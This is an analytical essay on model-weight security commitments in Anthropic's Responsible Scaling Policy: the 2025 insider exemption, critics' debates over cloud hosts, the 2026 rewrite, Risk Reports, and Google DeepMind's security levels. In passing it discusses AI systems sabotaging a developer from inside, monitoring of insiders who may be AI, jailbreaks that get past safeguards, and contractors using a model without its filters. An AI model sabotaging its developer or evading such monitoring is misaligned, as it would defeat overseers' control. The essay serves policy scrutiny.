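The recruiter has a laptop, an email account and a database of job applicants. To steal the weights, he would have to break into systems he has no login for, or trick a colleague who has one. He is a basic insider, and both versions of the policy require Anthropic to stop him.

The infrastructure engineer keeps the servers that run Claude working and has standing access to them. Version 2.1 required Anthropic's model-weight security to stop her too, but version 2.2 doesn't.

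A researcher who gets access to the servers for two weeks to run an experiment is harder to classify. During those two weeks, she is clearly a sophisticated insider. Before she applies, she is a basic insider because she has no access, but also a sophisticated insider because she can request it. The policy doesn't say which definition takes precedence. Anthropic probably meant to exempt her, since otherwise the words "can request" would have no effect. In that case, she is out of scope all year because of access she uses for only two weeks.

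| Employee | Access to the servers | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 | Version 2.2, if a foreign government recruits them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | None | In scope | In scope | Out of scope |
| Researcher | Temporary, on request | In scope | Out of scope, on the likelier reading | Out of scope |
| Infrastructure engineer | Standing | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

"Can request" also doesn't require the request to succeed. Taken literally, it would exempt the recruiter too if the company let him submit one. A more sensible reading is that it covers staff whose jobs make them eligible for access, which could still be a lot of people. If most staff reach the weights through the temporary, approved requests that Anthropic described when it activated ASL-3, the exemption covers the system's ordinary users and not just a few administrators.

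The policy's glossary doesn't define "systems that process model weights" either. The phrase might cover only the machines that hold the weights in memory, or it might also cover any tool that lets an employee work with the weights, such as by starting a training run or examining the model's internals. A large share of an AI company's technical staff do that sort of work.

### A gang with an engineer's login

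Anthropic still has to stop organised cybercrime groups, including a gang that infects an infrastructure engineer's laptop and uses her login. Most defences that stop such a gang would also hinder the engineer if she tried to steal the weights herself.

Soon after the amendment, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if the exemption applies to many technical employees, he doubted Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime without also meeting the old requirement on insiders.

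I think that is mostly right, but the engineer still has some advantages that the gang lacks. She can touch her physical security key when prompted, she knows which alerts the security team ignores, and she can give a colleague a believable reason to approve her request. The amendment lets Anthropic leave those advantages unaddressed. How much that matters depends on how many of its controls rely on employees being honest.

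Version 2.2 also doesn't say how to classify an attack in which the gang bribes the engineer instead of hacking her, since criminals are in scope but sophisticated insiders are not. Under version 2.1 both were in scope, so this wasn't a problem.

### Where this leaves ASL-3 on RAND's scale

RAND intends its SL3 to stop insiders who start with significant access, a description that fits an infrastructure engineer much better than a recruiter. Anthropic's amended standard exempts the insiders SL3 is mainly meant to stop, while still covering those RAND worries about least at this level.

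The old footnote was much closer to SL3. It exempted highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders, who belong with the state operations in OC4 and OC5, which SL3 isn't designed to stop. So the gap between ASL-3 and SL3 on insiders dates from May 2025. ASL-3 still requires more than SL2, which doesn't cover insiders.

This comparison is about what Anthropic has to achieve. Its actual defences may do better, since two-person approval can stop a single dishonest employee.

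### Eight days before the deadline

The amendment took effect on 14 May 2025. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for it. Greenblatt published his criticism the next day. He welcomed the new protections but objected that Anthropic had "quietly" lowered the requirement just before having to meet it, which he said "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work".

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic might have broken the earlier version of the policy. The company needed ASL-3 security, or an equivalent temporary measure, as soon as it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 required it. He worried that the controls Anthropic had ready met the new footnote but not the old one, and asked why else the company would have changed it.

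He offered several innocent explanations himself:

- Anthropic may have had measures that met the old requirement but cost too much to keep up for long.
- It may have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new version took effect.
- A late security review may have found a weakness, which the company covered with temporary measures until it changed the policy.
- It may have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because it would mean the company had made the decision eight days or less before release.

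The timing makes it likely that the approaching activation prompted the amendment, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic breached its policy. The policy allows Anthropic to change its own rules if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new version before it takes effect. Anthropic would have been in breach only if, before 14 May, it held a model that needed ASL-3, the model's protections did not meet the requirements in the old footnote, and no adequate temporary measure was in place. Nobody outside the company has the information to check that.

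Outsiders don't know how many people the amendment exempts either. Greenblatt thought it could be a high fraction of employees if "systems that process model weights" covers every way of working on the weights except a restricted interface that the company is very confident is secure. Anthropic could publish the number, or even a rough percentage, without helping an attacker much.

Greenblatt mentioned another drawback. An employee who understands security can judge the company's defences simply by asking how easily she could steal the weights herself. Under the old footnote, an answer of "quite easily" was evidence that Anthropic was failing its own standard, but under the new one, the policy does not require the company to fix the problem if she has access.

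### Anthropic's reasons

According to Greenblatt, Anthropic described the change as minor. Anthropic doesn't use that word in the version 2.2 change log, but argues there that the dangers ASL-3 is meant to address "do not warrant protection against either group" of insiders. It gives a different reason for each capability threshold that triggers the standard.

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covers models that help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic says the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thinks this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft of the weights. It also says that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they don't change the level of risk significantly.

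This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, since anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But a jailbreak is easier to undo than a theft. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires Anthropic to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, whereas nobody can fix a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer. If one employee posts the weights online, anyone can download them, so having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would do.

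If jailbreaks are a bigger danger than theft, that is also a reason to worry less about every kind of thief, including the criminal gangs that Anthropic has kept in scope. To justify exempting only the insiders with access, Anthropic needs to show that they are less likely than a gang to steal the weights, or much harder to stop. In the change log, Anthropic says there are few such insiders, but it doesn't compare them with gangs or discuss the cost of stopping them.

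The practical demands of tighter security may well have played a part. In the discussion of Greenblatt's criticism, someone asked how security could slow down research, and one participant gave two examples. A second, randomly chosen person might have to inspect all the code and commands whenever a researcher did anything unusual with the weights, or the company might have to cut its offices and data centres off from the internet. Measures like these would be a heavy burden on a company whose researchers work with the weights every day.

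Anthropic set the AI R&D-4 threshold, which covers models that can do an entry-level researcher's job, because of a danger that generally doesn't depend on theft. It fears that an AI system, rather than a human insider, would sabotage the company from inside. Yet the policy requires the ASL-3 Security Standard at this threshold, and Anthropic defines that standard by which thieves it stops. The risk of sabotage may justify some of the standard's controls, such as monitoring and limits on who can change code, but it is a poor reason to require the standard as a whole.

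Greenblatt disagreed with both reasons. On weapons, he pointed out that thieves may want a model for other purposes, such as making money. The stolen model could then spread widely, and people will keep finding better ways to get dangerous help from it. On AI research, he argued that a model that can replace junior researchers could speed up the field considerably, so the risk grows if a careless or hostile developer gets it.

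Greenblatt also made a more general objection, which I find the most convincing. ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model between the thresholds that trigger it and those for ASL-4, not only for the weakest. Anthropic's reasons concern a model that has just crossed CBRN-3 or AI R&D-4, but the same standard, with the same exemption for insiders, applies until a model can substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI progress. He guessed that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until AI was making AI research about five times faster, and warned that the company might be late to notice when that happened. He thought AI R&D-4 should trigger ASL-4 security instead.

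He was much less worried about Opus 4. He had some sympathy for the view that security matters little at CBRN-3, and he didn't think temporarily weaker security for this one model was a big deal. He thought other companies had made worse security commitments, and he gave Anthropic credit for publishing and explaining its changes.

### Could Amazon, Google or Microsoft steal Claude?

Some months later the word "insider" caused another argument, this time about people who don't work for Anthropic at all. It began with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the LessWrong post that accuses Anthropic of a probable breach over the companies that host its weights. Oliver Habryka published it on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. His argument has five steps:

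1. Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams.
2. No exemption covers such a team at a cloud company. Its members don't work for Anthropic, so they aren't insiders. They don't fit the exemption for about ten non-state actors either, because they have no state backing and need no novel attack chain. If Amazon and Google counted, so many other organisations would be equally capable that the total couldn't stay near ten.
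3. Customers can use Claude in a wide range of the cloud companies' regions, so the weights are probably in many ordinary data centres without unusual precautions.
4. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines. It could alter the access logs, for example, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of the model went to a different machine.
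5. A competent team with that much access could get the weights out of a running machine. Anthropic has itself published a paper on what it would take to prevent this, and Habryka says most of the measures in it aren't yet standard in data centres.

Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised. He didn't think the company was being especially reckless, and he had long considered its security commitments unrealistically aggressive.

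Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud. Habryka asked whether this meant that the cloud companies couldn't extract the weights even if their own executives wanted to, and agreed that if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

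Clinton makes different claims in his two replies, but both can be true. Anthropic can apply the same protections in every data centre even if those protections can't stop the data centre's owner. In his second reply, Clinton seems to rely on the exemption rather than the strength of the defences.

A commenter whom Habryka calls Holden, and who referred to Anthropic's policy as "our RSP", relied directly on the amendment to argue that the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, wherever they worked, and cited the US government's cybersecurity agency in support. He thought these people belonged in one category because they are all hard to defend against, and because a company already has selfish reasons to keep their number small and vet them.

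Holden added that, with models at this level, he worried about individuals or small groups of terrorists, and that security which kept out "most opportunistic attackers" was enough. This was his personal view, but Anthropic uses the same words for its lower standard, ASL-2, which calls for a system that can likely thwart "most opportunistic attackers". ASL-3 is supposed to stop organised cybercrime groups as well.

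### Habryka's answer

Habryka replied that hardly anyone outside Anthropic would read "insider" that way. He said he had discussed it with five to fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was "pretty confident" that Holden's reading was unusual. An informal poll of his own contacts isn't strong evidence, but he also argued that the reading would let Anthropic send an unprotected copy of the weights to the head of a rival company without breaching its standard, because the recipient would become an insider as soon as Anthropic sent them.

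He then pointed to the words "systems that process model weights". Data centre managers can walk up to the machines and perhaps log in to them, so they seem to have access to such systems. But nobody has authorised them to use the weights.

Holden then narrowed his definition. He said he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he still didn't know, "even after asking around", why the policy was worded differently. That leaves the definition with two possible meanings, and each creates a problem for Anthropic.

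- If access to the machines is enough to make someone a sophisticated insider, the cloud companies' managers are out of scope. But then the exemption is very large, and the promise about corporate espionage excludes some of the companies best placed to carry it out.
- If a sophisticated insider needs permission to use the weights, the exemption is much smaller. But then most data-centre managers don't qualify for it, so Anthropic must be able to stop them.

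Anthropic has to stop any of the managers who lack authorised access, whether they count as basic insiders or as outsiders, because both are in scope. It is therefore keeping its promise only if those managers would fail to steal the weights. Holden guessed that stealing them would be quite difficult for such people but said he wasn't confident. Habryka thought that many of them could do it if their executives helped.

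### Fifty people or three thousand

During the argument, Habryka said that he and others he had asked had assumed, on reading the policy, that the exemption covered about 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders. He thought Holden's definition would raise this to between 2,000 and 3,000.

Both figures are Habryka's, and neither comes from a count. The lower one reflects what he and his contacts had expected the policy to mean, while the higher one depends on including people at the cloud companies who can reach the machines. Holden disputed the higher figure. He thought most of the people covered by his definition worked at Anthropic, and he didn't believe that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka later said that "hundreds" of people had both the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights, but that it might be only tens.

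So the public doesn't know the number to within a factor of thirty. This matters because Anthropic's justification relied on only a relatively small number of employees who might be capable of theft. That is believable for 50 people, but much less so for 3,000, many of whom work for Anthropic's competitors.

### Would a cloud company try it, and would it succeed?

Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of such a theft, and something like a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Another participant in a related exchange estimated about a zero chance that Microsoft had a team spying on its American customers.

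Habryka defended his view with a hypothetical case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best AI model, stealing a rival's weights raises the chance of having it by ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 30% × 10%, or 3% of the company's value. The expected loss is 10% of the cost of getting caught, so the theft pays if that cost is below 30% of the company's value.

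His critic thought the consequences would be far worse, with executives in prison and permanent damage to the company. I think the critic is closer to right, because the calculation leaves out what executives would personally lose, and a theft on this scale would need several people to keep quiet. But big companies do sometimes commit fraud that looks stupid afterwards. Habryka's example was Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests.

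Participants also disagreed about whether the theft would work. One argued that physical access to a server doesn't give anyone access to the customer's data. Amazon's Nitro servers, for example, have no administrator account that lets Amazon staff see what a customer is running, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to the hardware have a long history of successful attacks. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a design can lock out every employee who follows normal procedures and still fail against a team that can take the machine apart.

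### What the wording supports

The policy's text supports Habryka's reading of "insider" more than Holden's. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and in the change log it justifies the exemption by citing the small number of "employees". The policy also deals with partners' systems in a separate requirement. Holden's reading has some support too, because security professionals often use "insider" broadly, and when Anthropic activated ASL-3 it required partners to protect the weights against their own "insiders".

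The text supports Habryka's conclusion less strongly, because whether Anthropic is in breach depends on whether a cloud company's team would succeed. Clinton said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships, so outsiders can't check this.

Under the policy, Anthropic resolves unintended ambiguities like this one by following the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and it aims to clarify the wording in its next update. So in practice Anthropic decides whether cloud companies' staff are in scope, and it doesn't have to announce its decision until it next revises the policy.

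Habryka suggested three ways to fix the wording. He preferred an explicit exemption for the major cloud companies. Failing that, Anthropic could choose a different word for the people it wanted to exclude, or at least define "insider". He thought leaving major US competitors out of scope was defensible as long as the policy was clear about it. He later called the old version of the policy "obviously unworkable", according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 rewrite.

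Holden said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point. He also concluded from the argument that a policy probably shouldn't go into this much detail, because nobody can be confident in advance which details will reduce risk.

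## What did Anthropic's 2026 rewrite do to the list of attackers?

Anthropic never settled who counts as an insider under its ASL-3 standard, and nine months after the amendment it withdrew the whole list of attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the old safety levels with a different structure. Four revisions followed. The last, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November, according to Anthropic's list of versions.

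Version 3.4 doesn't list the seven groups that ASL-3 security had to stop or the two it didn't have to. It also doesn't define basic or sophisticated insiders, or specify whether the cloud companies that host the weights count as attackers. The insider exemption appears only in the change log, as a record of what Anthropic did in May 2025.

In an appendix, Anthropic says it still uses "ASL-3" to name the protections on its current models. For future models, it found lists of required controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and which attackers that argument should address. This is a reason to drop lists of controls, which Anthropic had mostly done in 2024, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also dropped the list of attackers.

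The remaining promise is that Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on the model's answers, access rules and "a number of noteworthy security controls". In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate web page of safety goals, Anthropic still aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It hopes and expects that its current measures will be enough, but says it can't assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

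Suppose criminal gangs get much better tools in 2027 and can beat the defences Anthropic built in 2025. Anthropic would be failing its standard under the old policy, which covered organised cybercrime, but under the new one it could argue that it had kept its promise because its controls were as rigorous as before.

### A plan for Anthropic and a recommendation for everyone

The new policy centers on a table of four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic describes what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk low. It calls these industry-wide recommendations ambitious and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

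| Threshold | Anthropic's own security plan | Security recommended to the industry | Attackers named in the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Individuals and relatively small teams |
| Helping a well-resourced team make new ones | At least ASL-3 protections, applied to more uses of the model | Roughly RAND's SL4 | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups |
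| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Internal barriers, code review and monitoring | The AI system itself |
| Automating research in key fields, including AI | Security research projects and central monitoring of AI development | Roughly RAND's SL4, plus controls on insiders | Teams backed by top-tier states; insiders with the most access |

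As in version 2.2, there is no threshold for cyberattacks.

For known weapons, Anthropic names the people who would do the harm rather than those who would steal the model. A developer should be able to argue that neither its product nor theft of the weights will make small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Read literally, this wording fixes a weakness in the old policy, because it covers a gang that steals the weights and sells them to a novice.

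But the only security measures Anthropic expects this to require are precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control over third-party apps and software updates. Anthropic also used "opportunistic" for the attackers in its lower standard, ASL-2, and RAND uses it for OC2. The word doesn't cover a criminal syndicate that spends months on one target, so at this threshold a company could follow the industry recommendation and still have weaker security than ASL-3 required in 2025.

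For new weapons, by contrast, Anthropic now openly plans for less security than it believes the danger calls for, although it is free to do more. It thinks a model past the new-weapons threshold needs security roughly at SL4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states. But it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which didn't have to stop states that target the company. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had said it expected to need ASL-4 for the nearest equivalent threshold.

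Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. The February wording covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers models that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could design and release a weapon without recruiting such a specialist. That is harder for a model to do, but the threshold is easier to cross in another respect, because the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

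### States and chief executives come into scope, on paper

Anthropic's recommendation for automated research covers the widest set of attackers that the company has named. They include users backed by "top-tier states", whom ASL-3 exempted if they targeted the company, and malicious employees "with maximal levels of access", such as the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. In May 2025 Anthropic argued that there were too few such employees to matter much. That argument was about weaker models, so Anthropic hasn't contradicted itself, but the recommendation would clearly cover the infrastructure engineer whom the amendment exempted.

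Anthropic wants a developer to show that these insiders couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Stealing a model is only one way they might do so. An engineer might also use an internal tool with fewer restrictions than the public product, or secretly modify a model. Anthropic therefore recommends internal rules on use, backed by barriers and monitoring that even the chief executive can't easily get around.

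SL4 doesn't quite fit the states that Anthropic names, because RAND didn't design it to stop those states' top-priority operations. Stealing a model that could automate AI research would probably be one of those operations, so a developer could reach SL4 and still lose its weights to the attackers it was supposed to stop. But Anthropic asks for security "roughly in line with" SL4 and wants the requirement based on the strongest plausible attacker, so a developer might need more than SL4.

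In the rewrite, Anthropic also says that a developer need only defend against attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". For example, if the American and Chinese governments enforced the same safety rules on their AI companies, those companies wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The new policy exempts these attackers because they could be trusted to handle a stolen model safely, rather than because they would gain little from it, which was the old policy's reason for exempting attackers. But a company willing to secretly steal weights may also be willing to break the safety rules without being noticed.

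### When does the SL4 recommendation start to apply?

The strictest security depends on a model crossing the automated research threshold. Version 3.0 kept much the same test for this as the old AI R&D-5 threshold, which was two years of AI progress in one year. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling what researchers get done doesn't necessarily double progress.

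In version 3.4, Anthropic gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second is for the rate of progress to double, plausibly because of automation, compared with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

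In the July change log, Anthropic says the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. That makes sense if the purpose is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but less sense as a trigger for security. A thief with plenty of computing power would want a model that does most of a laboratory's research even if the laboratory's own progress stayed constant, and under this definition Anthropic wouldn't yet be recommending SL4 for that model.

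### Why Anthropic says it can't do this alone

Anthropic published a defence of the rewrite on the day it took effect, saying that ASL-3 had proved feasible at reasonable cost but that the higher levels might be "outright impossible" without collective action. The company had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away, and it had planned to fill in the details later. It had also hoped to work with governments on the safeguards that one company couldn't manage alone, but governments had been slow to act. Anthropic could have written an ASL-4 standard that was easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

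Anthropic also argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to the world. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic and two other companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights this year. The chance that somebody steals at least one model is about 49%. If Anthropic alone cuts its risk to 2%, the total only falls to about 37%. The benefit is even smaller if a thief who would accept any of the three models picks an easier target instead. But if Anthropic is the only company with such a model, the same effort cuts the total from 20% to 2%.

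The policy's promises about competitors roughly follow this logic. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
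- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if it has to.
- If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the most likely situation, in which Anthropic and two rivals reach the threshold within a few months of each other and one of the rivals has poor security. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from other companies, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report containing that case.

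The collective argument is strongest when other companies' models are just as good and easier to steal. It shows that security at one company would achieve less than it seems, but not that one company can't provide it. As evidence that one company can't, Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". But the standard in Anthropic's own table is roughly SL4, and nothing it quotes from RAND is about that level. Its defence therefore leaves open whether one company could reach SL4.

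Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that even the remaining promises don't bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the change leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. He says Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one. He accepts that nobody can know every red line in advance, but thinks it's a bad sign if a company can't state any.

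Anthropic already judged its own security under version 2.2, so that part of the complaint isn't new. The rewrite changed what it has to judge. Under the old list, an employee or a critic could ask whether a criminal gang would fail and, if not, accuse the company of a breach. Oliver Habryka did this with the cloud companies. The new policy sets a higher standard that critics can hold Anthropic's security up against, but falling short of it isn't a breach.

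### The security goals

Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to reach it. Anthropic had four main security goals in 2026, and the table gives its own account of them as of 19 October.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
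|---|---|---|
| Prototype of AI research under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
| Prototype of a check on which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| "Leveling up across the board" | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic widened it in October |

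The two prototypes were Anthropic's "moonshot" projects, its term for ambitious research into protection from the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old versions, includes the original list of candidates from February, two of which dealt directly with insiders. One was a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, and the other a system in which even researchers would never handle the raw weights. Anthropic chose neither as a moonshot, though it may be working on them elsewhere.

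For the extreme security project, Anthropic wanted to learn how it would work on isolated networks with only limited remote connections, and how much that would slow people down. The formal goal for 2026 was only to list the necessary parts and make a first estimate of costs and timelines. In May, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months to put more people on its general security improvements. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

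By October Anthropic had built test environments and run real workloads in them. It had done little on physical security, but had begun using the controls from its inventory. It also planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". This is a notable change from May, and isolated environments would make remote theft harder for a state as well as for a gang. But running a finished model in isolation is probably easier than doing all the company's research that way, so Anthropic may still be right to doubt the larger project.

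For the other moonshot, Anthropic built a system that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This would help expose an attacker who had broken in and secretly altered or replaced a model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying one. As part of this work, Anthropic now signs all its internal model traffic, and the signing has so far caught one harmless fault.

The goal of keeping central records is the most relevant to the employees whom Anthropic exempted in 2025. Under the slogan "eyes on everything", Anthropic wants to log every critical activity in developing its models and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. This would cover engineers with standing access, because the system would examine what they did after logging in. But monitoring prevents a theft only if somebody reacts before the copy is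 complete. Otherwise it helps identify the thief afterwards.

"Leveling up" is the broadest goal. Anthropic aims to finish "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, reasoning that attackers target the weakest point. In October it added the security of data centres and computing platforms to the list because it is building more of its own facilities. These facilities could eventually reduce its reliance on the cloud companies that Habryka worried about, but they would also make Anthropic responsible for guards, locks and hardware that its hosts now look after.

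Anthropic recommends SL4 once its systems can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could plausibly happen "as soon as early 2027". The target date for "leveling up", its main programme for hardening its systems, is July 2027. Anthropic expects to have finished most of its goals before it crosses the threshold, but on its own forecast the programme could finish several months too late. It also hasn't said that completing the programme would achieve SL4.

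### What the Risk Reports add

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must describe its security measures and how well they work, and state whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds and whether it is meeting the matching recommendation. It must then either keep to the practices it has described or disclose any noteworthy change. In principle, readers should be able to learn from the reports how far Anthropic's security falls short of what it recommends.

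The first one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. For known weapons, its executive summary describes the people who might misuse a model as "individuals or small groups with limited resources". The summary also lists "controls to prevent theft of model weights" among the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, but doesn't specify which thieves those controls are meant to stop.

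Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help well-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons, and that the model was far from automating research. On those judgements, neither of its recommendations for SL4 applied, so Anthropic could be well below SL4 and still meet its own recommendations. But it rated the risk from new weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty", so it had only limited confidence that it didn't yet need stronger security.

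Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, was less reassuring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on its security content, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its earlier rating for known weapons after finding that some of its filters had been missing for eleven months. The February report had understated a risk because Anthropic didn't know the filters were missing. The filters applied to the model's output, not its weights, but a company can also be unaware of gaps in its weight security.

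The August report also describes unauthorised access to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used for unassigned work. For about two weeks they could access Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

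Nobody took any weights, so the case isn't evidence that Anthropic's weight security failed. It does show that people with quite ordinary access can get part of what a thief wants, namely a powerful model without some of its safeguards. Anthropic could end their access once it knew, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August edition, he says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it "rather alarming". His approval depends on the company not having left out the worst, which he can't check.

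Outside review could help with that, but it has so far been narrow. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research, whereas Anthropic describes how it protects the weights in the chapter on known weapons and in an appendix. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The same objection applies to security, since the SL4 recommendation doesn't start until automation is complete or progress has doubled. METR's conclusions cover Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview.

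Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Roughly once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, such as publishing Risk Reports on time. That review would not show whether a thief could get the weights.

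## Which attackers do Google DeepMind's security levels address?

Google DeepMind's framework gives each dangerous ability a numbered security level, and readers have to look up the number in RAND's report to find most of the attackers it covers. Google DeepMind has never published a list of attackers like the one Anthropic withdrew. The current version of the framework, from April 2026, calls for protection against insiders and well-funded criminals when a model is dangerous because it helps with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The only level meant to protect against targeted operations by states applies once a model can fully automate the work of Google's own AI researchers. Google can approve a model whose security falls short of the recommended level.

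### Five levels without instructions for using them

In version 1.0 of the framework, from May 2024, Google set out its own security levels and gave a rough RAND equivalent for all but the lowest.

| Google's level in 2024 | What it involves | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, status quo | Ordinary company security, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1, controlled access | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models | Level 3 |
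| 2, lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need | Levels 3 to 4 |
| 3, high-trust developer environments | Staff can reach models only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations | Level 4 |
| 4, advanced protection | People generally can't reach the weights at all, even with a colleague's approval | Level 5 |

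Google DeepMind's security levels are mostly defined by how few of Google's own staff can access the weights. The only outside attackers Google mentions are "well-funded adversaries", who should find it hard to breach level 4. Readers could infer more from the RAND levels Google gives as equivalents, but the equivalence is loose, and Google took it from a working paper that came before RAND's final report.

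Google also listed seven capability thresholds, such as helping a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. It didn't match any of them to a security level, so readers couldn't tell whether a model that reached one would get level 3 security.

Critics noticed this at once. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a forum post from the week before the Seoul summit, said the framework contained no commitments and barely connected safety practices to the results of risk assessments. A longer post, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, called the framework a step in the right direction but said it lacked specificity and firm commitments. Some readers also thought the thresholds were very high for "level 1", though this was hard to judge without knowing what protections each threshold would trigger.

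The critics were right about security, and Google would probably have agreed. It called the framework exploratory, hoped to have it working by early 2025, and listed matching thresholds to security levels as future work.

In version 1.0, Google said it would put deployment or development on hold if a model neared a threshold before the right protections were ready, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from crossing the threshold without those protections. Version 2.0 weakened this to something a response plan "may involve". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold, though they do set conditions for continuing to develop a model.

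### RAND's numbers replace Google's

Google replaced its own security levels with RAND's in February 2025. AGORA's archived copy of *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) lists a RAND level for each misuse threshold. Google recommended SL2 for models that help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it.

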